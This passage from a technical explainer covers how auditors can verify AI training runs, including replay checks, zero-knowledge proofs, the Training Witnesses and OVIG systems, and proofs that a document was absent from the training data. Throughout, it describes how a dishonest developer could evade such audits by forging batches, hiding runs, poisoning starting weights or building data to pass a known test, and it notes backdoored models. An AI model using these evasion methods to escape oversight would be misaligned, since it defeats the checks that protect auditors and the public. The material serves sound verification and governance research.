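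Auditing in windows, however, gives a dishonest trainer a new way to avoid detection. If the seed selects a false step, the trainer could claim that the system crashed, return to an earlier saved state and repeat the window honestly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore treat late proofs and any interruption after the seed's release as failures. They also warn that their error bound applies only to a single freeze at the end of the run, so a windowed audit needs its own analysis.

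*SciCheck* (2026) checks short segments of consecutive steps, each starting from a saved state. This requires fewer saved states but tests fewer separate parts of the run. Suppose the auditor checks 100 segments of ten steps instead of 1,000 separate steps. The chance of finding at least one of 250 false steps is still about 92% if they are scattered evenly, but drops to about 23% if they are consecutive.

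### What proving every step would remove

If the trainer proved every step and merged the proofs recursively, the term (1 − f)ᵏ would disappear from the error bound, because catching a false step would no longer depend on sampling it. The trainer also could not hide a secret training run inside a single false step. The $1.4 billion estimate is a rough guide to the cost, excluding merging. The trainer would need about 300,000 GPUs to finish the proofs within 100 days.

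The checks inside each step would still cover only a sample of entries. A trainer could alter a very small fraction of the entries in a matrix and hope that none were among the 4,605 sampled. Detecting changes to 0.1% of the entries as reliably as changes to 1% takes ten times as many samples. Recomputing every entry would remove this uncertainty, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would require 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints per step. At their assumed proving speed, a single step would take 1,024 GPUs about 174 years.

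## Checking by re-running steps, and why different batches can look the same

An auditor who is allowed to see the data and the weights can check a training step by repeating it and comparing the result with the trainer's, so no zero-knowledge proof is needed. In a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, repeating one step costs about $1,000, while proving it costs an estimated $14,000. The hard part is deciding how closely the two results must agree.

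### Replaying part of a run

The trainer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the training state, and records which batches it used between them. The auditor picks a segment of the run, loads the checkpoint at its start, trains on the listed batches and compares the resulting weights with those in the next checkpoint. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed rechecking chosen segments this way and comparing the training data with stored hashes. Jia and colleagues developed this replay method into proof-of-learning the following year.

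The auditor can check segments separately because a step's result depends only on the current state and the batch, not on how training reached that state. Repeating the entire run and comparing only the final weights would work much less well. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) explains that small errors build up, so the same starting weights can lead to very different final ones. Restarting from a saved checkpoint removes the accumulated error.

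*SciCheck* adds commitments to this procedure. At the end of each epoch, the trainer hashes its checkpoints into a Merkle tree and posts the root on a public ledger. An audit seed, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, then determines which segments to check. The trainer can then delete the other checkpoints, so it never stores more than one epoch of them plus the selected segments. The auditor measures the replay error relative to how far the weights moved, so a segment where they moved little is allowed only a small error.

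### Why honest replays differ

Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 in 32-bit floating point gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding a second 1 also changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A GPU splits each large sum into many parts, and different routines combine the parts in different orders. The software often runs quick speed tests to choose the fastest routine.

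Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the effect on four small models. They repeated each step ten times from the saved weights and calculated the distance between the results: the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all the weights. These are the largest distances they found for LeNet, a digit classifier with about 62,000 weights:

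| Conditions | Largest distance |
|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers, same GPU | About 10⁻⁸ |
| 32-bit numbers, different GPU models | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic settings, same GPU | 0 |
| Deterministic settings, different GPU models | About 10⁻⁶ |
| Partly in bfloat16, a 16-bit format | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

Deterministic settings make the software add numbers in a fixed order. This removed the error on the same GPU, but different GPU models can still use different orders.

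Proof-of-learning therefore allows a tolerance ε. Following the definition in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a log is valid if every step satisfies

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, Bᵢ)) ≤ ε

where θᵢ and θᵢ₊₁ are the logged weights before and after the step, Bᵢ is the logged batch, g repeats the step and d measures the distance. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the auditor should set the tolerance above the error of honest replays and far below the distance between separate training runs that made different random choices.

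A passed check shows only that the logged batch could have produced the logged weights. Researchers have produced logs that pass even though the training they describe never took place. These forgeries depended on a tolerance the trainer knew in advance, and Suliman and colleagues note that some were fragile when the auditor changed its settings. The forgeries are still a good reason to fix the data order beforehand and demand an exact match where possible.

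### Forged batches

The toy model shows how different records can produce the same weights. At the start of the second epoch, w is 2, and records 4, 11 and 3 have gradients −1, 2 and 2. An outside record with x = 4 and y = 7.5 also has a gradient of (8 − 7.5) · 4 = 2. If the trainer used it instead of record 11, w would still become 1.9, and a replay using record 11 would pass.

The match is easy because this model's gradient is a single number. In a real model, a substitute batch has to match thousands or billions of numbers at once, though only to within the tolerance. *zkUnlearner* (2025) calls a match with no error exact forgery and a match with a small error approximate forgery. The substitute may differ in size from the original batch, unless the rules fix the batch size.

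Thudi and colleagues studied forging because of machine unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of someone's data from a model. A dishonest developer could leave the model unchanged and edit the log, replacing every batch that contained the person's data with one that gives nearly the same update. The edited log would pass as evidence of training without that data, so they conclude that a log can't prove that a record wasn't used in training.

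Large batches make forging easier because averages vary less than individual values. Let σ² be the variance of the update from a single record, added up over all the weights. For a batch of b randomly chosen records, the chance that the update lies within ε of its expected value is at least

1 − σ²/(bε²)

If σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1, this is 90% for a batch of 1,000 and 99% for a batch of 10,000. Two independent batches of the same size therefore give updates within 0.2 of each other at least 81% of the time at the smaller size and 98% at the larger. For any tolerance above zero, large enough batches from the same source become interchangeable.

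Thudi and colleagues tested this on a LeNet classifier trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. For training steps that had used a chosen image, they searched random batches without that image for the one that produced the closest update. The errors were below 10⁻⁴, and about 10⁻⁶ with batches of 1,000. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the search could use only 1,000 of the 60,000 images.

### Whether forgeries exceed hardware noise

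Suliman and colleagues report that earlier papers on forging treated these errors as indistinguishable from hardware noise without measuring the noise. They ran the attacks themselves and compared the two:

| What the forger replaced | Number format | Forging error compared with the largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times as large |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times as large |
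| One record in 2,000 | 32-bit | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| One record in 100 | bfloat16 | Between equal and about 10 times as large |

For LeNet, the result for whole batches implies a forging error of at least about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the lowest error that Thudi and colleagues reported for a similar model. Forging errors seem to depend heavily on the setup.

How easily a forger can replace a record also depends on the record. Once a model predicts a record well, the record's gradient is small, and the forger can easily find another record with a small gradient to replace it. Most gradients are still large early in training, so good replacements are harder to find then. In a run of many epochs, the forger has to replace every use of the record, including the early ones, so a few good matches late in training aren't enough.

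Researchers also disagree about how much error to tolerate. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues argue that the auditor should accept no error, because the same seed, software and hardware always give the same result. No existing forging attack would pass such a check. Suliman and colleagues agree that this works on the original hardware but consider it unrealistic as a general rule. In their example, an auditor sets the tolerance at 10⁻⁸, the error it measured on its own GPU. An honest trainer who used a different GPU model could then fail with an error of 10⁻⁶. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ would accept the honest run but might also accept forgeries as close as the best ones Thudi and colleagues found.

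A perfect forgery would pass at any tolerance. For fully connected networks, the simplest kind, Suliman and colleagues proved that two different single records with ordinary labels can't have the same gradient. Larger batches can. If each record has d numbers and the network's first hidden layer has d₁ units, infinitely many other batches give the same gradient whenever

d · b > d₁(d + b)

A digit image has 784 pixels, so with 8 hidden units and a batch of 32, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528. With 100 hidden units, the condition holds only for batches of at least 115. But these substitute images usually contain pixel values that no image file can hold. Nobody knows an efficient way to find valid substitutes, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding them is infeasible.

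*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, 2025) also found that suitable substitutes are scarce. The share of possible records whose gradient matches a target to within ε shrinks as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a record and r depends on how the model's gradients vary. If d − r is 100, halving ε makes suitable records about 10¹⁵ times rarer. This limits a forger who picks records at random, but a cleverer search could still succeed.

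### What a fixed order changes

A forger has to choose the substitute batch after seeing the update. A trainer that committed to the dataset before learning the seed can't do this, because the auditor accepts only the prescribed batch.

The trainer can still train on outside data and log the prescribed batch, but its update must match the one the prescribed batch would produce. If the match has to be exact, the new weights are the same as if the trainer had used the prescribed batch, so the trainer gains nothing from the outside data in that step.

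A tolerance leaves the trainer some room to steer the weights. Shifts of 10⁻⁶ in the same direction at each of 100,000 steps could move the weights a distance of 0.1, if training neither amplifies nor cancels them. Ordinary rounding errors of that size, if they pointed in random directions, would add up to only about 0.0003. An auditor who checks each step separately can't tell deliberate shifts from rounding errors.

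### The cost of an exact match

To make exact replay possible, the trainer has to use deterministic routines throughout the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 GPUs:

| Sequence length in tokens | Normal time per step | Deterministic time per step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
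| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the slowdown comes from the backward pass through attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. Longer sequences require more of this computation. At the same percentages, the slowdown would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million to the cost of a $100 million run, or five to 25 times the cost of the $326,000 audit that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest.

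The measurements cover only one way of dividing a model among GPUs. Large runs often also use tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix calculations and requires the GPUs to add up their partial results at every layer. The available deterministic methods cut the speed of that communication by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the effect on total training time might be small because GPUs can calculate while they communicate, but they haven't tested this on a full run.

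Two different batches could leave identical weights after rounding, because rounding can erase small updates, as in fixed-point arithmetic. In bfloat16, for example, neighbouring values just above 1 are 1/128 apart. The auditor should therefore check for an exact match in the full-precision weights, if the trainer keeps them, and in the optimizer's running averages.

### The memorisation test

Choi and colleagues' 2023 work on Proof-of-Training-Data included a check that doesn't repeat any training steps. It relies on a model's tendency to do slightly better on records it has just trained on, an effect that fades as training continues.

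The auditor takes the checkpoints at the start and end of a segment and measures how much the model's error on each declared record fell between them. The auditor then subtracts the average fall on records held out of training. For example, if the error on a declared record falls from 3.20 to 2.95 while the average error on held-out records falls from 3.30 to 3.25, the extra fall is 0.25 minus 0.05, or 0.20. If most of the records declared for a segment show no extra fall, the trainer probably didn't use them there.

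The test can therefore expose a trainer who left out declared data or used it at a different time. Choi and colleagues reported that their checks together caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

This check is much weaker against added data, because the declared records still leave their usual traces when the trainer mixes in undeclared ones. In experiments by Liu and Sharma, it didn't reliably detect additions. *OVIG* tested an adapted version on ten-step segments, with an attacker who tried to change a language model's answers on 100 chosen examples. The attack succeeded on 86% of them, the same rate as with no check.

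### Training Witnesses

In Training Witnesses, which Liu and Sharma released in September 2026, the replay takes place on the trainer's own machines. A protected program runs alongside training and writes a signed record of each step:

1. Before the step, the program records a short sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state and hashes of the batch.
2. The trainer computes the step, and the program records the same information about the new weights and optimizer state.
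3. The program derives a random number from these entries, the previous record and a secret. The number decides whether to replay the step.
4. If it selects the step, the program restores the earlier state, reruns the declared update and compares the results.
5. The program signs the record with a key that it uses only once, and links it to the previous record by a hash.

The trainer has to commit to a step's result before learning whether the program will replay it. The secret also stops the trainer from trying different versions of a record until one avoids a replay. The program reruns the same compiled code on the same hardware, so it avoids the numerical differences between GPU models.

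The batch entry contains two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash fixes the whole batch, while a rolling hash of every passage of L tokens lets someone search for a particular text. For a passage with token numbers d₁ to d_L, the rolling hash is

d₁a^(L−1) + d₂a^(L−2) + … + d_L (mod p)

where a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. With a = 10 and p = 97, the tokens 5, 2 and 7 give 527, which leaves a remainder of 42. To get the hash of the next passage, the program removes the contribution of the 5, multiplies by 10 and adds the new token, so long passages take no more work than short ones.

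Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix Q with fewer columns and hashes the much smaller product, called a sketch. For example, if a row has three weights and Q is a single column of equal numbers, the sketch depends only on the sum of the weights. Changing one weight changes the sketch, but raising one by 0.1 and lowering another by 0.1 doesn't. In general, if Q has l columns, a change that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in every row it affects.

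To catch such hidden changes, each replay also compares one randomly chosen weight. If the program replays a share p of the steps, and a hidden change must affect at least G of the model's n weights, the chance of missing it in one step is at most about

1 − p · G/n

This guarantee is weak for small changes. At a replay rate of 1%, the guaranteed chance of detecting a hidden change to 2,000 of 2 billion weights is only one in 100 million. Liu and Sharma also tried to train a model with 100 million weights to behave differently while keeping its sketch the same. The sketch still detected every altered model they reported, but a more capable attacker might evade it.

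The system was tested on models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. When the program replayed 1% of steps, training the largest model, which was split between two GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

The auditor doesn't have to repeat any training, but it has to trust a program that runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter the program, copy its code or imitate it. They obfuscate the code to make it hard to understand, and describe the protection of its Python parts as "best-effort". A trainer who extracted the secret signing material could write valid records of steps that never happened. The formal version of the protocol uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, and obfuscation is a faster compromise. The auditor must also inspect the starting weights, because the system doesn't prove what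 went into them.

### OVIG

*OVIG* gives the replay to a committee and assumes that most of its members are honest. Before training, the client publishes on a blockchain the seeds, data order, training rules, tolerance, and Merkle roots of the dataset and starting model. The provider then trains the model, saves its state every s steps and publishes a root over the saved states. A new random value selects the segments to check only after that root is published.

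Each committee member replays a selected segment from its saved starting state. The member now has two versions of the final weights, its own and the provider's. It computes a gradient from each version on the same batch and compares the two gradients number by number.

The check sorts the absolute and relative differences by size and compares percentiles of each, from the 1st to the 100th, with separate limits. The segment fails if any percentile is over its limit. The check uses the whole spread of differences because a single distance can hide a large change in a few numbers, and because some training operations shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights.

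The client or a helper sets the limits by replaying a short honest run on different GPUs, recording the largest differences and multiplying the resulting percentiles by three. The experiments used nine NVIDIA GPU models and one AMD model. Comparing all 24.9 million gradient values in one test took 7.3 seconds per step, but a random sample of 200,000 gave almost the same limits in 0.04 seconds.

OVIG caught every attack in tests on a language model, a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. The simulated provider skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, calculated with lower precision or altered the input data. For the two text models, altering the data meant changing only one token, which still typically produced differences hundreds of times the limit or more.

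A more careful attacker pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as far as each check allowed. The table gives the percentage of attacks that changed the model's answer at different segment lengths, both for OVIG and for a proof-of-learning check that measures only the distance between weights.

| Model | Weight distance, 1 step | Weight distance, 100 steps | Weight distance, 2,000 steps | OVIG, all three lengths |
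|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B (language model) | 0 | 13 | 100 | 0 |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 60 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Honest replays drift further apart over long segments, so the tolerance on weight distance has to grow, which lets an attacker alter the weights more without being detected. The results are strong for OVIG's way of measuring differences, but the tests didn't include an attacker who searched for outside records with nearly the same gradient as the prescribed batch. The results also apply only to segments the committee checks.

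Long segments require much less storage. In a million-step run that trains 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, saving these weights at every step would take about 100 terabytes, while saving them every 2,000 steps takes about 50 gigabytes. With five committee members checking 5% of the segments, OVIG adds an estimated 14.3% to the computation. An alternative that records rounding decisions to make replay exact on any hardware would need about 1,149 times as much storage.

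The committee must see the data and the saved weights, so OVIG doesn't suit a trainer who wants to keep them secret. It also doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's state.

The tolerance can also lead to honest providers being rejected. When the limits came from a different setup, OVIG wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest segments on average and 1.1% in the worst case, where the limits came from a different dataset. The provider loses its payment and part of its deposit if any checked segment fails. Checking 5% of the example run means checking 25 segments. If errors in different segments are independent, an honest provider would have about a 1.4% chance of rejection at the average rate and about 24% at the worst rate. The client should therefore calibrate the limits on the dataset it wants the provider to use.

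## What a passed check does not show about the data

If the trainer proves every step of a run and proves that every batch followed the agreed order, the auditor knows that training on the committed dataset turned the declared starting weights into the declared final weights. Other data can still reach the finished product in several ways, and the auditor learns little from the proof about what the committed records contain.

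### Data that shaped the starting weights

A trainer could train on pirated books for a month, commit to the resulting weights and describe them as random. Every later training step would be correct. Later training on clean data may not remove what the model learned from the books. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, hidden behaviour from poisoned text survived such training.

If a model is trained from scratch, the trainer can make the starting weights checkable by deriving them from the training seed. An auditor who is allowed to see the weights can then regenerate them and compare hashes, which takes little computing. If the weights are secret, the trainer has to prove in a circuit that it generated them correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues commit to the starting weights but leave the proof of origin to an upgrade they haven't built. That upgrade would need an exact public description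 of the generator, including how it rounds numbers and the order in which it fills the matrices.

Their constraint counts suggest that such a proof would cost about $10,000 for 405 billion weights, less than proving one full training step. This estimate assumes that one Poseidon compression can produce or hash eight weights, and that a lookup table turns the random bits into suitable starting values.

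When a trainer fine-tunes public pre-trained weights, as ZkAudit allows, a matching hash confirms which base model was used but not what data that model was trained on. A bank that fine-tunes a public language model on its own letters could prove every fine-tuning step and still not know whether the base model had been trained on a particular novel. To find out, it would need a proof of the base model's training that ends with the weights where fine-tuning begins. OPEN-1B, whose training steps outsiders can repeat, is one of the few base models that could support a similar check without a zero-knowledge proof.

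### Other runs and later training

A trainer can complete a perfect run on the committed dataset, publish the proofs and sell a different model. Customers who can download the weights can hash them and compare the result with the last state of the proved run. The trainer should publish a separate hash of the weights, because customers don't usually receive the optimizer's running averages.

When customers reach the model only through a website, the provider has to prove that the committed weights produced the answers. The fastest system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found takes up to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights. Proving every answer is therefore impractical, but a customer could demand proofs for a few random ones. The provider must commit to each answer before it learns which ones it will have to prove.

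The model in a product often differs from the last state of the main run because providers store its weights with fewer bits, average several checkpoints or fine-tune it to follow instructions. Each of these changes the hash. The first two are fixed calculations, so one extra proof can cover each. Fine-tuning needs its own chain of step proofs, starting from the last committed state. A proof of training also doesn't cover any documents the product looks up while answering.

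Some auditors also want to know about models that the trainer never releases, which requires monitoring the trainer's machines. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose recording the traffic between machines, either with a passive device that the auditor owns or with a programmable network card that signs its reports. If training is deterministic, a step's inputs determine its traffic, so the trainer can replay the step and prove that the logged values match the recorded traffic. This rules out a log of calculations that never ran on the cluster. The device also counts exchanges between machines, so undeclared steps would make the count higher than the declared steps account for.

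The device detects only traffic on the links it monitors. Traffic between GPUs inside one machine never reaches it, so it would not detect fine-tuning on a single machine with eight GPUs. It would also miss a run in another building. The security argument assumes that the trainer hasn't tampered with the device or colluded with whoever controls it.

Compute accounting could narrow this gap by comparing the chip time a company had with the time its declared runs needed. In the same design, each step proof adds the step's arithmetic operations to a running total and shows that the total is within a declared limit:

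F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t) ≤ F_max

This adds fewer than 100 constraints per step, but the total covers only the declared run. Finding other runs requires an inventory of the company's chips and an explanation for their unused time. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs, the number used for Llama 3.1 405B, provides 393,216 GPU-hours a day. If the company couldn't account for 5% of them over 80 days, the gap would be about 1.6 million GPU-hours, worth about $3.1 million at $2 each. That is more than enough for a hidden fine-tuning run, but crashes and maintenance could easily explain a gap of that size.

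| Check | What it could reveal | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing downloadable weights | Release of a different model | Usable now |
| Proving selected answers | A different model behind a website | Research systems, up to 13 billion weights |
| Network observation | Extra steps on a monitored cluster | Components exist, but no complete system |
| Compute accounting | Separate runs on known chips | Relies on companies' own reports |

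Speed is one obstacle to network observation. A 400-gigabit-per-second link carries 50 gigabytes per second, but NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card can hash only about 10 gigabytes per second. Another obstacle is that the communication software has no stable public format for converting training values into the bytes sent over the network. Chips designed for verification could monitor the computation itself, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect them to take six to ten years.

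*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying training data and computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems. The European Union still relies on self-reporting to apply its threshold for the most closely regulated models, 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

### Records that are not what they seem

A Merkle root fixes the bytes of each record, but it can't show whether the record is accurate, legal or safe to learn from. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name data poisoning as a main limitation of ZkAudit.

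A partial remedy is an audit function, a program that the trainer runs over the committed data and weights. The auditor chooses the function, such as a search for copyrighted images, and the trainer publishes its output with a proof that it ran correctly. The reported cost of an audit is as little as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The proof doesn't show that the function itself is accurate, so a flawed search could still miss copyrighted images.

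Large datasets would make this expensive, so the trainer can run the function on a random sample instead. Suppose that a classifier checks n random records for medical content. The chance that the share it would flag in the whole dataset exceeds the share in the sample by ε or more is at most

e^(−2nε²)

With a random sample of 34,600 records, the chance of underestimating a category's share of the dataset by more than one percentage point is at most 0.1%. That is accurate enough to check a limit on medical text. But one percent of a billion records is ten million, so the sample could easily miss the few hundred documents needed for a poisoning attack.

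A trainer who knows the classifier can also rewrite forbidden records until they pass. The auditor can prevent this by revealing the classifier only after the trainer has committed to the dataset. This adds no computation, but the auditor needs a new classifier for the next dataset, because the trainer has seen this one.

Wrong labels are hard to find even with a good function. Dahme's attack relabelled 48 trucks as cars in a set of about 9,600 recordings. An auditor could compare the labels with a second classifier's predictions. But if that classifier were wrong 5% of the time, its predictions would differ from about 480 correct labels, and the 48 wrong ones would be hard to pick out.

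Text written by another model is even harder to trace to its original sources. A trainer could train one model on pirated books, have it write summaries, then commit only to the summaries and train the final model on them. The books would influence the final model without any of their text appearing in the dataset.

Some problems are easier to detect in the finished model. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) make a series of small changes to the weights, each based on a small batch, and measure how much each change raises the model's error on the training data. The measurements were less stable for models that had backdoors or had overfitted their training data, including some that scored well on ordinary tests. For an image classifier, proving this measurement took 89 minutes, while proving every training step would have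 taken an estimated 118,671 hours (about 13.5 years).

This check can raise suspicion, but it doesn't identify the bad records. Tan and colleagues also assume that the committed dataset is authentic, as they say earlier work on proofs of training does. Their threat model excludes a trainer who can choose or forge the dataset.

### Datasets built to pass a known test

Many certificates combine a proof of correct training with a proof that the model meets some standard, such as 95% accuracy on an audit dataset. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trainer who knows the audit data can satisfy such a certificate with a bad model. The trainer builds training data that teaches the model to behave well on the audit records and badly elsewhere, then trains on it honestly. Every proof is valid because the deception happens before the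 trainer commits to anything.

In one attack, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data from the same source. In another, a model treated men and women almost equally in the audit and almost as unequally as possible afterwards. Standard statistical tests regularly failed to distinguish the constructed training data from the audit data.

The main experiments used decision trees and public datasets on subjects such as employment and credit. Tests on neural networks were only preliminary, so the results are weaker evidence about large language models. But the underlying problem is general. Six of the nine published certification schemes that Luck and colleagues examined were at least partly vulnerable, in several cases because their designers suggested using public audit data.

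The remedy is to change the order of events. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor draws new test records, and the trainer then proves the model's score on them. For n records, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than δ is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 records, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than two percentage points is at most 0.07%. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, it can accept a measured rate of up to 7% and conclude that the true rate is at most 9%. Halving the margin to one point at the same probability takes 40,000 records. The trainer sees the records during the audit, so the auditor needs a new set each time. Collecting them may be the largest expense, and the proof also takes more computation as the number of records grows.

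The same reasoning applies to public benchmarks for language models. A trainer could commit to a dataset full of rephrased benchmark questions, prove that every batch came from it, and report an excellent score on the benchmark. Questions written after the trainer has committed to the model are a better test.

Fresh test data doesn't help when the certificate is about the training process, because the trainer still supplies the training data. For example, differential privacy's guarantee covers a single record, so a trainer can weaken a person's protection by including their record several times. With ten copies, a certified ε of 1 guarantees only an ε of 10 for that person, which raises the factor e^ε in the guarantee from 2.7 to about 22,000.

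To find exact duplicates, a circuit can sort the records' unsalted hashes and check that each is larger than the one before. A trainer can defeat this check by changing one unimportant digit in each copy of a record. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so the trainer could prove that every record came from a different signer. They haven't built such a system, and somebody would have to stop the trainer from inventing signers.

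### Proving that a document was never used

A Merkle path proves that a record is in a dataset, but the publisher of a novel usually wants proof that the novel is not in it. With an ordinary Merkle tree there is no short proof of absence, so the trainer would have to open every record, even when the auditor knows that there were no other training runs.

A sorted tree makes the proof short. The trainer builds a second Merkle tree over the same records, arranged by the hash of their text. To show that a text is absent, it opens the two neighbouring records between which the text would belong. Suppose that the 12 toy records have these hashes, shortened to two digits:

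04, 11, 19, 27, 35, 42, 50, 58, 66, 73, 81, 94

If the publisher's text has the hash 61, the trainer opens 58 at position 7 and 66 at position 8. Nothing can lie between two neighbouring positions, so 61 isn't in the tree. For a billion records, the two paths take up at most 1,920 bytes.

The trainer also has to prove once that the whole tree is sorted and that it contains the same records as the tree used for training. Otherwise, the trainer could hide 61 at the end of the list or leave it out of the second tree. Under the earlier assumptions about Poseidon and GPU prices, rehashing a billion sequences of 4,096 tokens for this proof would cost about $21,000.

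These hashes can't have secret salts, because the publisher must be able to compute the hash of its own text. Without salts, a publisher that sees the neighbours' hashes could test guesses against them. The trainer can prevent this by proving both openings in zero knowledge.

A zero-knowledge set is an older construction that hides the other entries without a general-purpose circuit. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses the version by Micali, Rabin and Kilian. It works like a tree with 2¹²⁸ leaves, enough to give each possible hash its own leaf. The set's owner builds only the branches that lead to real entries and puts a special commitment at the top of each empty branch.

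Each commitment has the form c = g^m · h^r, where m is the message and r is random. On an empty branch, the owner chooses h = g^e and remembers e. The commitment is then g^(m + er), and the owner can open it to another message m′ by finding an r′ for which

m′ + er′ = m + er

When someone asks about an absent record, the owner uses this freedom to fill in a path to a leaf marked "absent". On branches that lead to real entries, nobody knows e, so the owner can't deny that those entries exist.

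In the thesis, the data owner rather than the trainer builds the set. Its example is a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training on stolen customer records. Showing those records to an auditor might break European privacy law, so the bank publishes a commitment to its records before training, and the trainer publishes a commitment to each training record. The auditor turns each of the trainer's commitments into a lookup key and checks a proof of whether that key is in the bank's set. If no key is in the set, the trainer used no exact copies of the bank's records.

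Sharma tested this on credit card data with linear and logistic regression, using up to 23 values per record and batches of up to 256. Proving a training step took up to about three seconds and produced a proof of about 80 kilobytes. Each lookup added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds, regardless of dataset size. The tests found every bank record without any false matches. But every training record needs its own lookup, so a billion records would produce 20 terabytes of proofs and take one computer about 52 days. With a sorted tree, the trainer needs only one proof for each text the publisher asks about.

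The thesis also does not prove that the trainer's two commitments, one by column for the training proof and one by row for the lookups, contain the same data. A dishonest trainer could train on the bank's records and submit harmless ones for the lookups. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

Both methods miss near-copies because even a small change to a record changes its hash or key. A trainer could add a space to the end of a chapter, or pack the chapter into a sequence with part of another document. Standardising spaces and capital letters before hashing removes the simplest disguises. Hashing every passage of, say, 50 tokens, as in Training Witnesses, finds copied text inside a longer record. But changing every 50th token alters every such passage, so editing 2% of a book would hide it completely. Shorter passages are harder to disguise but also match common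 phrases that the trainer didn't copy from the book.

Exact matching cannot detect a translation or a careful paraphrase. An audit function could measure how similar two texts are, but someone would then have to decide how much similarity counts as use. A dataset with no copy of a novel may still contain reviews and study guides that describe its whole plot.

A publisher without the trainer's cooperation has weaker tools. Membership inference uses the model's behaviour to guess whether it trained on a record. Sharma points out that such a test can't give a reliable false-positive rate without a comparison model trained on data that excludes the record. Watermarks are hidden patterns that a trained model may reproduce. They work only if the owner added them before the trainer obtained the data, and the trainer may be able to remove them.

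### Data that does not exist before training

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task, so the trainer can't commit to that data at the start. The trainer can instead commit to the tasks and the rule that will produce the attempts.

The seeds for the model's random choices matter most. Suppose a model answers a question with "4" 70% of the time and "5" 30% of the time. The agreed rule takes a number between 0 and 1 from the seed and chooses "4" if the number is below 0.7 and "5" otherwise. If the number is 0.82, the answer must be "5". Without a committed seed, the trainer could generate many answers and keep only those that push the model in the direction the trainer wants.

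Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe what else the commitment has to cover:

- the settings that control how the model chooses its answers
- the rule for scoring an attempt, such as whether a program passes its tests
- the earlier model that some methods use to keep the new one from changing too much

If another trained model scores the answers, it needs its own training commitment, because its training data indirectly shapes the final model. One recommendation is to start with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers.

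The trainer then has to prove the weight update and also prove that the current weights and the committed seed produced each stored attempt. No part of this has been built, and no estimate is given of how much computation it would take. Spot checks would reduce the computation, but they could again miss a false attempt.

The same method can cover text that a model generates for a training dataset. If the trainer commits to the model, prompts and seeds used, an auditor can regenerate some of the records and compare them with the originals. This shows where the text came from, but the auditor still needs to know what data that model was trained on.

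An auditor can't regenerate data that came from people or websites. A trainer who trains a model on users' conversations could publish the collection rules in advance, then publish a new Merkle root each day before receiving the seed that sets the order of that day's data. An auditor could then rerun the filters on the stored conversations, but couldn't tell from the roots whether the trainer had invented or deleted conversations before publishing the roots.
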